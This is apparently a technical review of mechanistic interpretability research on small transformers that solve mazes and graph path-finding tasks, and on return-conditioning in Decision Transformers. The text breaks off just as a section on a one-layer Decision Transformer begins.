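Stan can sometimes follow an extra connection when researchers add it as a feature inside the model, but it fails when they add the connection to the input text. It fails on the text because the connection adds four tokens, which pushes everything after it to later positions. Adding a feature doesn't move any tokens. Of all the models in the sweep, only those with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with longer connection lists than those in training.

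Up to about position 100 in the text, Stan's three attention heads look back one and three tokens from each semicolon. After that, they look back five and seven tokens, to the cells of the previous connection. The 24 connections of a fully connected 5 by 5 maze take up 96 tokens, so the change comes almost exactly where those lists end. Stan probably learned to gather connections only at the positions where they appeared in training. In a longer list, each later semicolon would store the connection before its own, and the last connection would not be stored.

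Spies and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about mazes with more active features than their training mazes had. For Stan, the evidence is limited to one extra connection at a time, in about a third of cases. Still, the extra connection creates a loop, and Stan was never trained on a maze with a loop, so its later layers can evidently handle some mazes that its first layer cannot assemble from text.

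### What "world model" requires

Spies and colleagues take their definition of a world model, "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations", from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. Under this definition, a representation needs to preserve only as much structure as the task requires. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which tests language models on grid mazes, cites the study as showing that transformers construct causal world models.

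Li and colleagues set more explicit conditions in their paper on the term "world model". They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same map, and "emergent" if no equally simple function of the output would. It is "causal" if the map determines some aspect of the network's output. They do not require the network to simulate the results of actions.

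The condition on learning matters here because the input to a maze solver lists every connection. Even so, a linear readout of the raw text is not enough to recover the connections. For example, in a square with cells *a* and *b* on top and *c* and *d* below them, one maze could connect *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and another *a*–*c* and *b*–*d*. Across all possible orders of the connections and of the cells within each, every cell appears in each position equally often in both mazes, so no weighted sum of the raw tokens can always tell the mazes apart. A maze solver's map therefore counts as learned, but only narrowly, because one attention layer is enough to combine the two cells of a connection.

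Terry's features meet the definitions reasonably well, because they represent individual connections and adding one redirects the path. Stan's features meet them less well. Li and colleagues allow for approximate cases, in which a network combines a partial world model with other heuristics, and Stan may be one of these. Each edit to either model changed only one connection, which is a weak test of structure. Editing many connections at once to turn one maze into another would show whether the model uses the whole map.

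### Good directions from an incoherent map

Another approach ignores the model's interior and judges the map by its outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model *m* recovers such a world *W* if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to } q,$$

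where *L* is the set of continuations that the model or the world allows. Checking only the next move can badly overstate success. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs deep, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

Two tests examine longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test checks whether the model separates different states. Both were applied to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths with noisy street lengths, and some from random walks.

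The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of its test trips, and a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to Manhattan.

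Beckmann and colleagues answered in 2026 by examining the internal map of the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT, and found it accurate. When they inserted the vector for one intersection and then supplied a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. They attribute most of the illegal moves to the model failing to track its position on this map. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of the residual stream, so another intersection can interfere when the signal for the true position weakens. This happens more on long trips, and the trips used for the reconstructed map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training.

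They also repeated the compression test and could decode the correct intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed. The test samples 30 continuations per pair, and a pair fails if even one is rejected. If rejections were independent, a rejection rate of only 2.3% per continuation would give a score of about 0.5, roughly what TaxiGPT scores. Moving the destination farther away without changing the two routes lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore come from difficult continuations rather than confusion about the current state.

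The repair experiment supports this account most directly. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The model losing track of its position thus explains most of the illegal moves on ordinary rides, but much of the failure on detours and compression remains after the repair.

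Their reply also covers only one of the three training sets. In the table below, the compression and detour columns come from Vafa and colleagues, and the two columns on the right come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes with 10% adversarial detours | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
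| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Internal and behavioural evidence both indicate that the models trained on shortest paths have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues were right about those models and right that finding short routes does not require a coherent map, but their conclusion about the random-walk model was too strong.

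Stan and Terry were also trained on shortest paths, but their task differs from the taxi model's. Manhattan never changes, so a taxi model can learn common routes without learning the streets, whereas a maze solver gets a new maze each time and has to take its connections from the text. Stan's failure on longer text is more like TaxiGPT's: both models have representations that work when a researcher activates them directly, but they fail to activate the right ones on unfamiliar inputs. A purely behavioural test would wrongly suggest that Stan has no map of the maze.

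Behavioural tests could still be useful for mazes. A list of 24 connections can be ordered in an enormous number of ways, and a model with a coherent map should accept the same paths whatever the order. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up from Vafa's group, proposes training a model further on small artificial datasets and checking whether what it learns is consistent with the states of the supposed world. Researchers could train Terry on a few examples of a new question about mazes, then check that its answers don't depend on the order of the list.

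The edits also leave most of the computation unexplained. Spies and colleagues traced how the first layer builds connection features, but not how the other five layers turn them into a route. Kniazev and Fijalkow got further with their Sudoku transformer, finding individual neurons in its last layer that detect when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and then promote that digit. A comparable account of a maze solver would have to include the target, because the connections alone do not determine which way to go at a fork.

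## How the target cell guides the path

There is less evidence about the target in mazes than about the map, and most of it comes from generated paths and attention patterns. Researchers who trained transformers to find paths in graphs have traced more of the computation. A maze without loops is a tree, so their results suggest what a maze solver might do.

### Ending at the target without respecting the walls

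Ivanitskiy and colleagues had Hallway and Jirpy each generate one path per maze for 256 unseen mazes of each type. They counted a path as valid if it never crossed a wall, even if it doubled back, and as reaching the target if its last cell was the target. They also tested single moves by giving the model the correct path up to that move.

| Test mazes | Model | Valid path | Target reached | First move correct |
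|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 trees | Hallway | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |
| 6 by 6 trees | Jirpy | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
| 7 by 7 trees | Hallway | 41.4% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| 7 by 7 trees | Jirpy | 29.7% | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| 7 by 7 with loops | Hallway | 74.2% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| 7 by 7 with loops | Jirpy | 26.6% | 98.4% | 54.3% |

On 7 by 7 trees, Jirpy ended at the target in 98.4% of mazes but produced a valid path in only 29.7%, so at least 68.7% of its paths crossed a wall and still ended at the target. At least 57% of Hallway's paths on 6 by 6 trees did the same. Both tests went beyond the models' training data. Jirpy had trained on dense mazes only up to 6 by 6, and Hallway had trained only on mazes without forks. On 6 by 6 trees, Jirpy's rates of reaching the target and producing a valid path differ by only 15 percentage points.

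These results show that both models usually have access to the target and can output it at the end of the path. This is easy to do, because the target appears between two fixed markers in the prompt and every training path ends with it. A program that moved at random, then printed the target and stopped, would score 100% for reaching it.

The training data may encourage such jumps. A shortest path in a tree enters a dead end only if the target is there, so training includes no examples of backing out of one. If the model's path enters the wrong dead end, the model can still follow the rule that a path's last cell is the target. Some example paths in the paper jump to the target from a dead end.

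A path has many chances to cross a wall but only one last cell, so the gap between the scores doesn't mean that the models represent the target better than the walls. On 7 by 7 trees, Jirpy chose the right next cell 88.7% of the time at a random point before the end of the path. If errors were independent, it would get ten such moves in a row right only 30% of the time.

The first move is a better test of whether the target guides the path. In a 7 by 7 tree, a cell has 1.96 exits on average, so a random choice of exit would be correct at least 51% of the time. Jirpy's first move was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for Hallway, even though Jirpy reached the target far more often.

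Hallway's paths on 7 by 7 mazes with loops are mostly valid but rarely reach the target, the reverse of the usual pattern. The paper does not explain this. A path that stops early counts as valid if it has crossed no walls, so the high validity score may not reflect good navigation.

The target guides the path when the mazes are familiar. Jirpy's path was exactly right in 82.4% of 6 by 6 trees, and the later models Stan and Terry did better on theirs. To get the path exactly right, a model has to take the correct exit at every fork and stop at the correct cell, which no model could do so reliably without using the target. How the models use it is still an open question.

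### Heads that attend to the target marker and to neighbours

To find the components involved, Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied attribution to Hallway. For each attention head *h* in layer *l*, they averaged

$$C_{l,h} = R_{l,h} \cdot \left( E(c) - \frac{1}{|V|-1} \sum_{t \neq c} E(t) \right)$$

over many mazes. Here *R* is the head's output after normalisation, *c* is the correct next token, *E* gives a token's embedding and *V* is the vocabulary. The score is high if the head favours the correct token over the average of all the others.

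This comparison is poor for finding components that use the target. Suppose one head adds one unit to the logit of the correct exit at a fork, and another adds one unit to the logits of both exits. In a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the first head scores 1 and the second scores 0.98, although the second doesn't help the model choose between the exits. Comparing the logits of the correct and wrong exits would distinguish the two heads.

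One head in layer 1 attends to the marker that closes the target's entry in the prompt at every step of the path. The researchers guess that it is part of a reversed induction head. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. In the reversed version, a later head would attend to the target, the token just before the marker. The model could then use the target to choose where to turn and when to stop.

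They did not test this guess, and the attention pattern has other possible explanations. An earlier head could have copied the target onto the marker, in which case the layer 1 head would be reading the target directly. Or, when the layer 1 head has nothing useful to copy, it might attend to a token that is always present. Hallway is also not well suited to this question, because in the corridors it was trained on, the target matters only for the first move and for stopping.

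Another head, in layer 5, which the researchers call an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells one step away from the current cell through an open connection. Across 200 examples, it also gave some attention to neighboring cells separated from the current cell by a wall. The route between two such cells always has an odd number of steps, like the seven steps from (1,0) to (2,0) in the 3 by 3 example.

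An adjacency head could supply legal moves, but its attention pattern gives no evidence that it favours the exit leading to the target. In a corridor, avoiding visited cells is enough to find the next move, because the current cell has only two connected neighbours and one is already on the path.

The Tuned Lens result has the same limitation, because it only compares Jirpy's predictions for connected cells with those for adjacent but unconnected cells. Comparing Jirpy's predictions for the two legal exits at each fork, layer by layer, could have shown when the target affects the choice.

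All of this evidence about components is correlational, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues left ablations to future work. Spies and colleagues intervened only on features for connections, and neither study reports changing the target's location in a model's internal representation. The connection edits do provide indirect evidence, because when Terry takes a newly opened shortcut, its later layers must be combining the altered map with information about where to go.

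### Searching backwards from the target

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete account of how a transformer uses a target. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each. The prompt lists the tree's edges in random order, then the target, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the target, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

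The model searches backwards from the target. A node may have two children but has only one parent, so the route up to the root involves no choices. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same kind of task, transformers likewise find the path from the target to the root and then reverse it. They write out both stages, whereas the model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained has to search internally before outputting each node.

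The 3 by 3 example maze becomes a tree if every connection points away from the start at (1,0):

```
(1,0) → (0,0) → (0,1) → (1,1) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (2,1) → (2,0)
                                  ↓
                                (0,2)
```

Suppose the path has reached the fork at (1,2) and the target is (2,0). The first layer does two things. For each edge, its head copies the parent onto the child's token, so the token for (2,1) also carries the label (2,2). The same head copies the target to the end of the path so far, where the model will predict the next node. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child matches the node it has just reached, and copies that edge's parent:

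| Layer | Node copied to the end of the path | Steps above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0), the target | 0 |
| 2 | (2,1) | 1 |
| 3 | (2,2) | 2 |
| 4 | (1,2), the current node | 3 |

The search has now reached the current node, so the next move is (2,2), the node it found just before. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". With six layers, the search can climb at most five edges.

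The start of this path is seven edges from the target, too far for the search from the target to reach. In such cases, the model also searches from other nodes, before it has read the target. It runs these searches at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens.

In the example, a register token that started from (1,2) would hold (1,2), (1,1), (0,1) and (0,0) after four layers. The main search would hold (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2). Both contain (1,2), so the last layers can join the two paths and find that the first move is to (0,0). This move is forced, but the same procedure would work at a distant fork.

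### How well the tests support backward search

Linear probes first showed that the target could be identified at the path tokens only after the first layer. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.03 before that layer to 1.00 after it. For identifying the whole edge at the child's token, the score rose from 0.11 to 1.00.

The main causal test swaps a head's output between trees. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two steps above the target, the researchers should be able to replace its output with the output from any other tree that has the same node there. This method is called causal scrubbing, and it measures how much of the model's performance survives:

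$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *L* is a prediction loss, and *L*₍random₎ is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability. After the swaps, the model kept nearly 100% of its performance when the target was at most five steps away. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers still had little effect. But swaps in the last two layers made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens, so the heads in those layers must do something else there.

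A head that contributed nothing would also pass causal scrubbing, because swapping its output would have no effect. Swapping in outputs from trees with a different node at that position would show whether the heads are necessary. Causal scrubbing also keeps the relevant node the same, so it does not show that a new target would redirect the path. Still, together with the probes and attention patterns, it makes a strong case for backward search on short paths.

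To test the register tokens more directly, the researchers replaced their activations after layer 4 with activations from a different tree. This had no effect when the target was up to four steps away, little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The model thus starts using the extra searches at about the distance where the main search has no layers left.

The model also has a shortcut that barely uses the target. The last two heads favour children of the current node and penalise leaves. According to *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers*, the group's own summary, the penalty applies to leaves other than the target. At the fork in the example, this shortcut would reject (0,2) as a dead end and choose (2,2) without searching back from (2,0). A correct turn therefore doesn't prove that the model searched, so test mazes need forks where both exits continue for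 several cells.

A maze solver could not use this algorithm unchanged. The tree's prompt has separate tokens for parents and children, but a maze's prompt does not indicate which cell of a connection is closer to the start. Searching back from (2,0), the model would reach a fork at (1,2), where one branch leads to (1,1) and the other to the dead end at (0,2). It would have to follow both branches or first work out each connection's direction. Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although preliminary checks of other orders suggested similar mechanisms.

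### Measuring distance to the target

A transformer with too few layers for a long backward search can still find short paths. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on about a million examples from connected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Unlike Brinkmann's trees, these graphs can have loops, and their edges have no direction. The models reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs that were not in the training data, while one-layer models could not learn the task.

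Each edge in the prompt ends with its own marker, like the semicolon in a maze prompt. In the second layer, some heads attend to the markers of edges that contain the current node, and others attend to the markers of edges that contain the target. In the four-head model, the target head attended to the target's edges 24 times as strongly, on average, as to other edges. After the first layer, edges that are close in the graph tend to have similar activation vectors at their markers.

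The researchers compared these vectors with a standard construction from graph theory. They first formed the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of these nodes if the edges share an endpoint. They then used its normalised Laplacian,

$$\bar{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where *A* records which nodes of the line graph are joined and *D* how many connections each has. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a set of coordinates, and well-connected edges tend to get similar ones. In the four-head model, distances between these coordinates had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between the model's edge vectors.

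Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it measures the distance between every edge at the current node and every edge at the target, then follows the current node's edge from the closest pair. At (1,2) in the example maze, the edge to (2,2) is two steps from the target's only edge in the line graph, while the other two edges are three steps away. The algorithm would go to (2,2) if the coordinates it uses preserved this order.

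The algorithm found shortest paths in 99.32% of test cases, almost the same rate as the transformer. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, but the researchers appear to have added more for each remaining graph until the algorithm succeeded. This makes its accuracy hard to compare with that of the transformer, which gets a single attempt. Similar accuracy also would not show that the two use the same method. A stricter comparison would fix the number of eigenvectors and check whether the algorithm and the transformer make the same mistakes and choose the same path when several are equally short.

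Experiments that varied the models' width give some support for this algorithm. A graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, and the researchers predicted that a stream with fewer than 45 dimensions could not represent the whole Laplacian. Models with a width of 32 failed, and those with a width of 64 or more learned the task. When the graphs had at most 25 edges, a width of 32 was enough. But we would expect much the same results from any method that needs a separate direction for each edge. Cohen and colleagues report no intervention on the edge vectors or on the target, so the evidence for this algorithm is weaker than for backward search.

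### What the target does in each algorithm

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles. Each model had six layers with one attention head per layer, and each token could attend to all tokens before and after it. When the training data was designed to make shortcuts useless, the models almost always chose the correct next node in graphs with up to 41 nodes.

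To find the algorithm, the researchers changed individual attention weights and patched activations to see which inputs mattered. They concluded that each node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer. The model builds these sets for all nodes at once and uses the target only to check which exit leads to it.

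| Study | Role of the target | How far the model can search | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Starting point of a backward search | One step per layer, extended by joining searches | Swapped head outputs, patched register tokens |
| Cohen and colleagues | Point from which the model measures distance | No step-by-step search | Attention patterns, correlations, changes in width |
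| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | Entry to look up in sets of reachable nodes | Up to twice as far with each layer | Changed attention weights, activation patching |

Depth alone does not determine which algorithm a model learns. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps. Six layers would allow nine steps, compared with five for the main search in Brinkmann's model. The proof shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but a trained maze solver may work differently. Some models that navigate may not search along a route at all. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), blocking a gridworld transformer's attention to the states between the agent and its goal gave no evidence of path planning.

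Researchers could help distinguish the three algorithms by patching the target's representation between two runs of a maze solver that differ only in the target. If the model searches backward from the target, the patch should change the next turn only when applied in the earliest layers, because later layers work from the cells already found. If the model measures distance or looks up the target in a set, the patch should still change the turn when applied just before that comparison.

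### A newer study of larger mazes

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, but their results do not isolate the target cell's role. The model has 27 million parameters and outputs the whole solved grid at once instead of one move at a time. It repeatedly updates two internal states, a fast low-level state and a slow high-level one. It produced valid paths for 24.7% of mazes after the first round of processing, 88.7% after the second, and about 93% by the end.

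Linear probes could tell with 98% accuracy whether a cell was within five steps of the target, but in a corridor, at most 11 of the 900 cells are that close. A probe that always answered "no" would therefore score almost 99% if the test cells were sampled evenly from such a maze. A separate set of probes on the high-level state was 84.9% accurate, and the directions from different training runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, compared with 0.79 for walls. Removing probe directions from the model changed its paths about as little as removing random ones.

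The researchers also replaced the model's internal state for one maze with its state for another. Without this patch, the model found valid paths in 92% of mazes. Replacing the low-level state lowered that rate by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round. The low-level state therefore contains information the model needs to find the path. But the two mazes had different walls, starts and targets, so any of these differences could have caused the drop. Patching between mazes that differ only in the target would isolate the target's effect.

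## What a requested return asks a Decision Transformer to do

A Decision Transformer receives a return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come, rather than a target cell like the one in a maze solver's prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this requested return to a command. The training objective determines the command's exact meaning, which is not "earn as much as possible".

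### The policy behind the request

During training, the model receives a state *s* and the return *R* that the recorded agent went on to earn, and it predicts the agent's action *a*. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the best prediction is the frequency of each action among the episodes that passed through *s* and went on to earn *R*. Bayes' rule splits this frequency into two factors, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022):

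$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P(R \mid s, a)\; \beta(a \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

Here *β*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the recorded agent chose *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*R* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it then earned exactly *R*. The denominator is the same for every action, so an action's probability is proportional to the product of these two probabilities.

An ideal Decision Transformer therefore imitates the episodes that ended with the requested return. The formula does not rank a return of 1 above a return of 0.6, so any preference for high returns has to come from whoever chooses the request. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) automates that choice with a separate rule that favours high but likely returns at each time step.

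The result also depends on how often the recorded agent chose each action. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but the agent chose it in only 10% of episodes, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and the agent chose it in the remaining 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the successes. A model asked for success would choose each half the time and succeed in 50% of episodes, although always choosing the better action would succeed in 90%. Asking for failure would make the better action even rarer, so neither request produces the best policy. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem, in which an action that the recorded agent rarely took stays unlikely even if it led to a high return.

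### Asking for the best outcome can select the worse action

Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If the recorded agent chose each action half the time, the formula gives these results:

| Requested return | Share of recorded episodes | Action chosen | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Gamble | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 50% | Safe | 0.6 |
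| 0 | 40% | Gamble | 0.2 |

The safe action never gives a return of 1, so a request for 1 always selects the gamble. The average return is then 0.2, half of what the recorded agent received. Requests for 1 and for 0 also produce the same behaviour, although 1 is the best outcome and 0 the worst. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

Selecting episodes by their return favors luck as well as good decisions, and a model can copy only the decisions. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested a similar task in which one action always gave a reward of 1 and two others were gambles that lost on average. The best average return they could get from a Decision Transformer was −0.02. They then grouped the episodes so that knowing an episode's group gave no information about chance events, and trained the model on each group's average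 return. This version achieved 1.0. In the example above, the groups would be the safe episodes, which average 0.6, and the gambles, which average 0.2, so requesting 0.6, the highest available return, would select the safe action.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate. In the gamble, if success means earning exactly 1, conditioning doubles the success rate from 10% to 20% but lowers the average return, because a return of 0.6 counts as failure. Russo warns that replacing a graded return with a threshold can cause this kind of mismatch.

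When the outcome is yes or no, such as reaching a target, conditioning on success is safe but may improve the policy very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agent chooses between them at random. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating the procedure from each improved policy converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy took. In Russo's example, the policy would need about 230 rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time. A Decision Transformer trained once on fixed recordings performs only one round.

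### When conditioning recovers good behaviour

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far an ideal model can fall short of a request, provided that each reward is subtracted from the request as it arrives:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *ε* is an upper bound on the probability that a step has an unexpected result, and *α* is the minimum probability that the recorded agent earned the requested return from any given start. In a deterministic environment *ε* is zero, so the model achieves at least the requested return whenever the data covers that request. Requesting the highest achievable return therefore gives an optimal policy if the data covers it.

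The 3 by 3 example maze meets these conditions. Suppose the recorded agent wandered at random among the open exits and received −1 for each move until it reached the target at (2,0). One episode in 96 would follow the seven-move shortest path, and a request for −7 would reproduce that path. At the fork at (1,2), the return-to-go would be −3, and every recorded episode that earned −3 from there went to (2,2). If the return-to-go at the fork were −5 instead, the model would go to (2,2) 45% of the time, enter the dead end at (0,2) 36% of the time, and turn back to (1,1) 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained only on random walks through a small graph produced optimal paths.

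Coverage gets harder as episodes get longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the number of episodes needed grows roughly as 10^(*H*/2), where *H* is the episode length. They also tested navigation to a goal in the middle of an open area, using recordings of an agent that drifted randomly towards one corner. Return-conditioned models performed well when the reward rose gradually near the goal, but struggled when only reaching the goal was rewarded. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, the models never learned to earn a positive return, because the agent usually spent longer in the ring in episodes where it reached the goal.

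Conditioning on a return also generally cannot join the good start of one episode to the good end of another. Methods that estimate the value of each state can do this because they learn from single steps rather than from each episode's total reward.

### How closely achieved returns follow requests

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried. The two matched almost perfectly in the video game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In another game, Seaquest, the model could exceed the best return in its training data.

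Later tests gave more mixed results. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) requested seven evenly spaced returns for each of four simulated robots. Returns are scaled so that 0 is near the bottom of each dataset's range and 100 is near the top. The table gives the mean absolute error between requested and earned returns, averaged over the four robots. A model that ignored the request and always earned 50 would have an error of 28.6.

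| Recorded episodes | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| From an agent's training, up to medium skill | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| From a medium agent and an expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| From one medium agent | 28.5 | 20.0 |

On recordings from a single medium agent, the Decision Transformer does no better on average than a model that ignores the requested return. A likely reason is that the differences between one agent's episodes come more from chance than from its choice of actions. In the formula, *P*(*R* | *s*, *a*) would then be nearly the same for every action, so the model would reproduce the agent's usual behaviour whatever return a person requests.

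The architecture also contributes to the error. On one dataset, Tanaka and colleagues found that the first attention layer gave little weight to the return tokens, and that the robot kept earning reward long after it had reached the requested total. The new version keeps returns out of the main sequence and feeds them into every layer separately. Its lower errors are stronger evidence of the architecture's role than the attention weights are.

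Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns across the benchmark's whole scale, including returns missing from the data. For HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the request. On the recordings from an agent's training, the root-mean-square error between requested and achieved returns was 30.9, about what a model would get if it achieved the same return for every request. Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns within the data's range and found a mean error of 7.2 on the same type of recordings. The two papers use different scales and error measures, but the data's poor coverage of the returns Yang and Zhang requested is the most likely reason for much of the gap.

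Yang and Zhang's method adds a learned estimate of each action's future return and penalises the model when a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimate. This gives the model a ranking of returns, which the original training objective lacks. The method reduced the average error over nine datasets from 21.4 to 9.0.

### The latest return is enough

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that a Decision Transformer needs only the latest return-to-go, not those from earlier time steps. Successive values differ only by the reward received between them, so the older ones add only information about past rewards. Under the standard assumptions for environments with a limited view, past observations and actions already contain everything relevant to the next decision, so these rewards are redundant.

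The new model removes all return tokens from the transformer's input and instead uses the latest return to rescale and shift the transformer's output just before the final action prediction. Scores on nine robot datasets rose by about 10% on average, although one dataset accounted for nearly half of the total gain.

Wang and colleagues' control experiment gives little support to their conclusion that the redundant returns can hurt performance. When they kept the original design and only blocked attention to older returns, scores changed by −0.7 to +1.5 points, compared with an average gain of 7.7 for the new design. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the latest return enters the model. Tanaka and colleagues found that errors rose when they removed the component that attends to the history of returns, though that component also reads the latest return.

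Differences in implementation can matter more than the design changes under study, which is another reason to compare designs cautiously. In the puzzle game 2048, all of Wang and colleagues' versions, including the standard Decision Transformer, succeeded in 93% of games. Paster and colleagues' Decision Transformer, trained on the same recordings, succeeded in 57%.

Redundant return tokens also complicate interventions. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, every return token has the same value, so changing just the latest one may have little effect because the model can still use the earlier ones.

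### A quality setting or a goal

A requested return doesn't specify a place or object, so it may set how well the model performs rather than give it a goal. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to select a level of skill, and Tanaka and colleagues suggest using it to match computer opponents to a player's ability. In Yang and Zhang's model of HalfCheetah, where reward depends mainly on forward speed, requesting a higher return makes the robot run faster. An internal direction that encodes the return in such a model could work as a speed control. Editing that direction would reliably change the robot's behaviour, even though the direction would not represent anything the robot was heading for.

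In the maze example, a researcher could easily mistake such a setting for a goal. Changing the return-to-go at the fork from −3 to −5 makes the model likely to choose the dead end, even though the target has not moved. Intervening on the return could therefore redirect the path without changing any representation of the target.

Calling the return a goal is easier to justify when the agent is rewarded only for reaching the target. The agent must then have reached the target in every episode with a positive return, so the returns contain information about where the target is, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues say that a return that stays constant until the end of the episode can be treated as the goal. Chen and colleagues tested a grid task in which the agent earned a reward at a door only if it had picked up a key two rooms earlier. Trained on 10,000 random episodes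 and prompted with the return of a successful episode, their model succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random actions. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well, with a success rate of 95.1%.

In this task, requesting a return of 0 instead of 1 could even make the agent avoid the door rather than pursue it. At the start, a request for 0 would hardly change the random behaviour, because about 97% of random episodes fail anyway. But if the agent had the key and stood one step from the door, the final step would guarantee a return of 1, so an ideal model asked for 0 would never take it.

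Even then, the model needs the door's location to decide which step to take or avoid. If the door is always in the same place, a return of 1 always occurs with that location, and a researcher may be unable to separate the two. Training with doors in different places would allow a clearer test. The researcher could copy the activation for a return of 1 from one episode into a second episode, where the door is elsewhere and the requested return is 0. If the agent then goes to the second episode's door, the activation controls whether the agent goes to the door. If it heads for the first door's location, the activation also encodes that location.

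## A one-layer Decision Transformer avoiding obstacles

In a Decision Transformer with only one layer, researchers can try to trace a requested return from the input to the chosen action. Bloom and Colognese (2023) attempted this in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, using a model that steers an agent past moving obstacles to a green square.

### The task and the model

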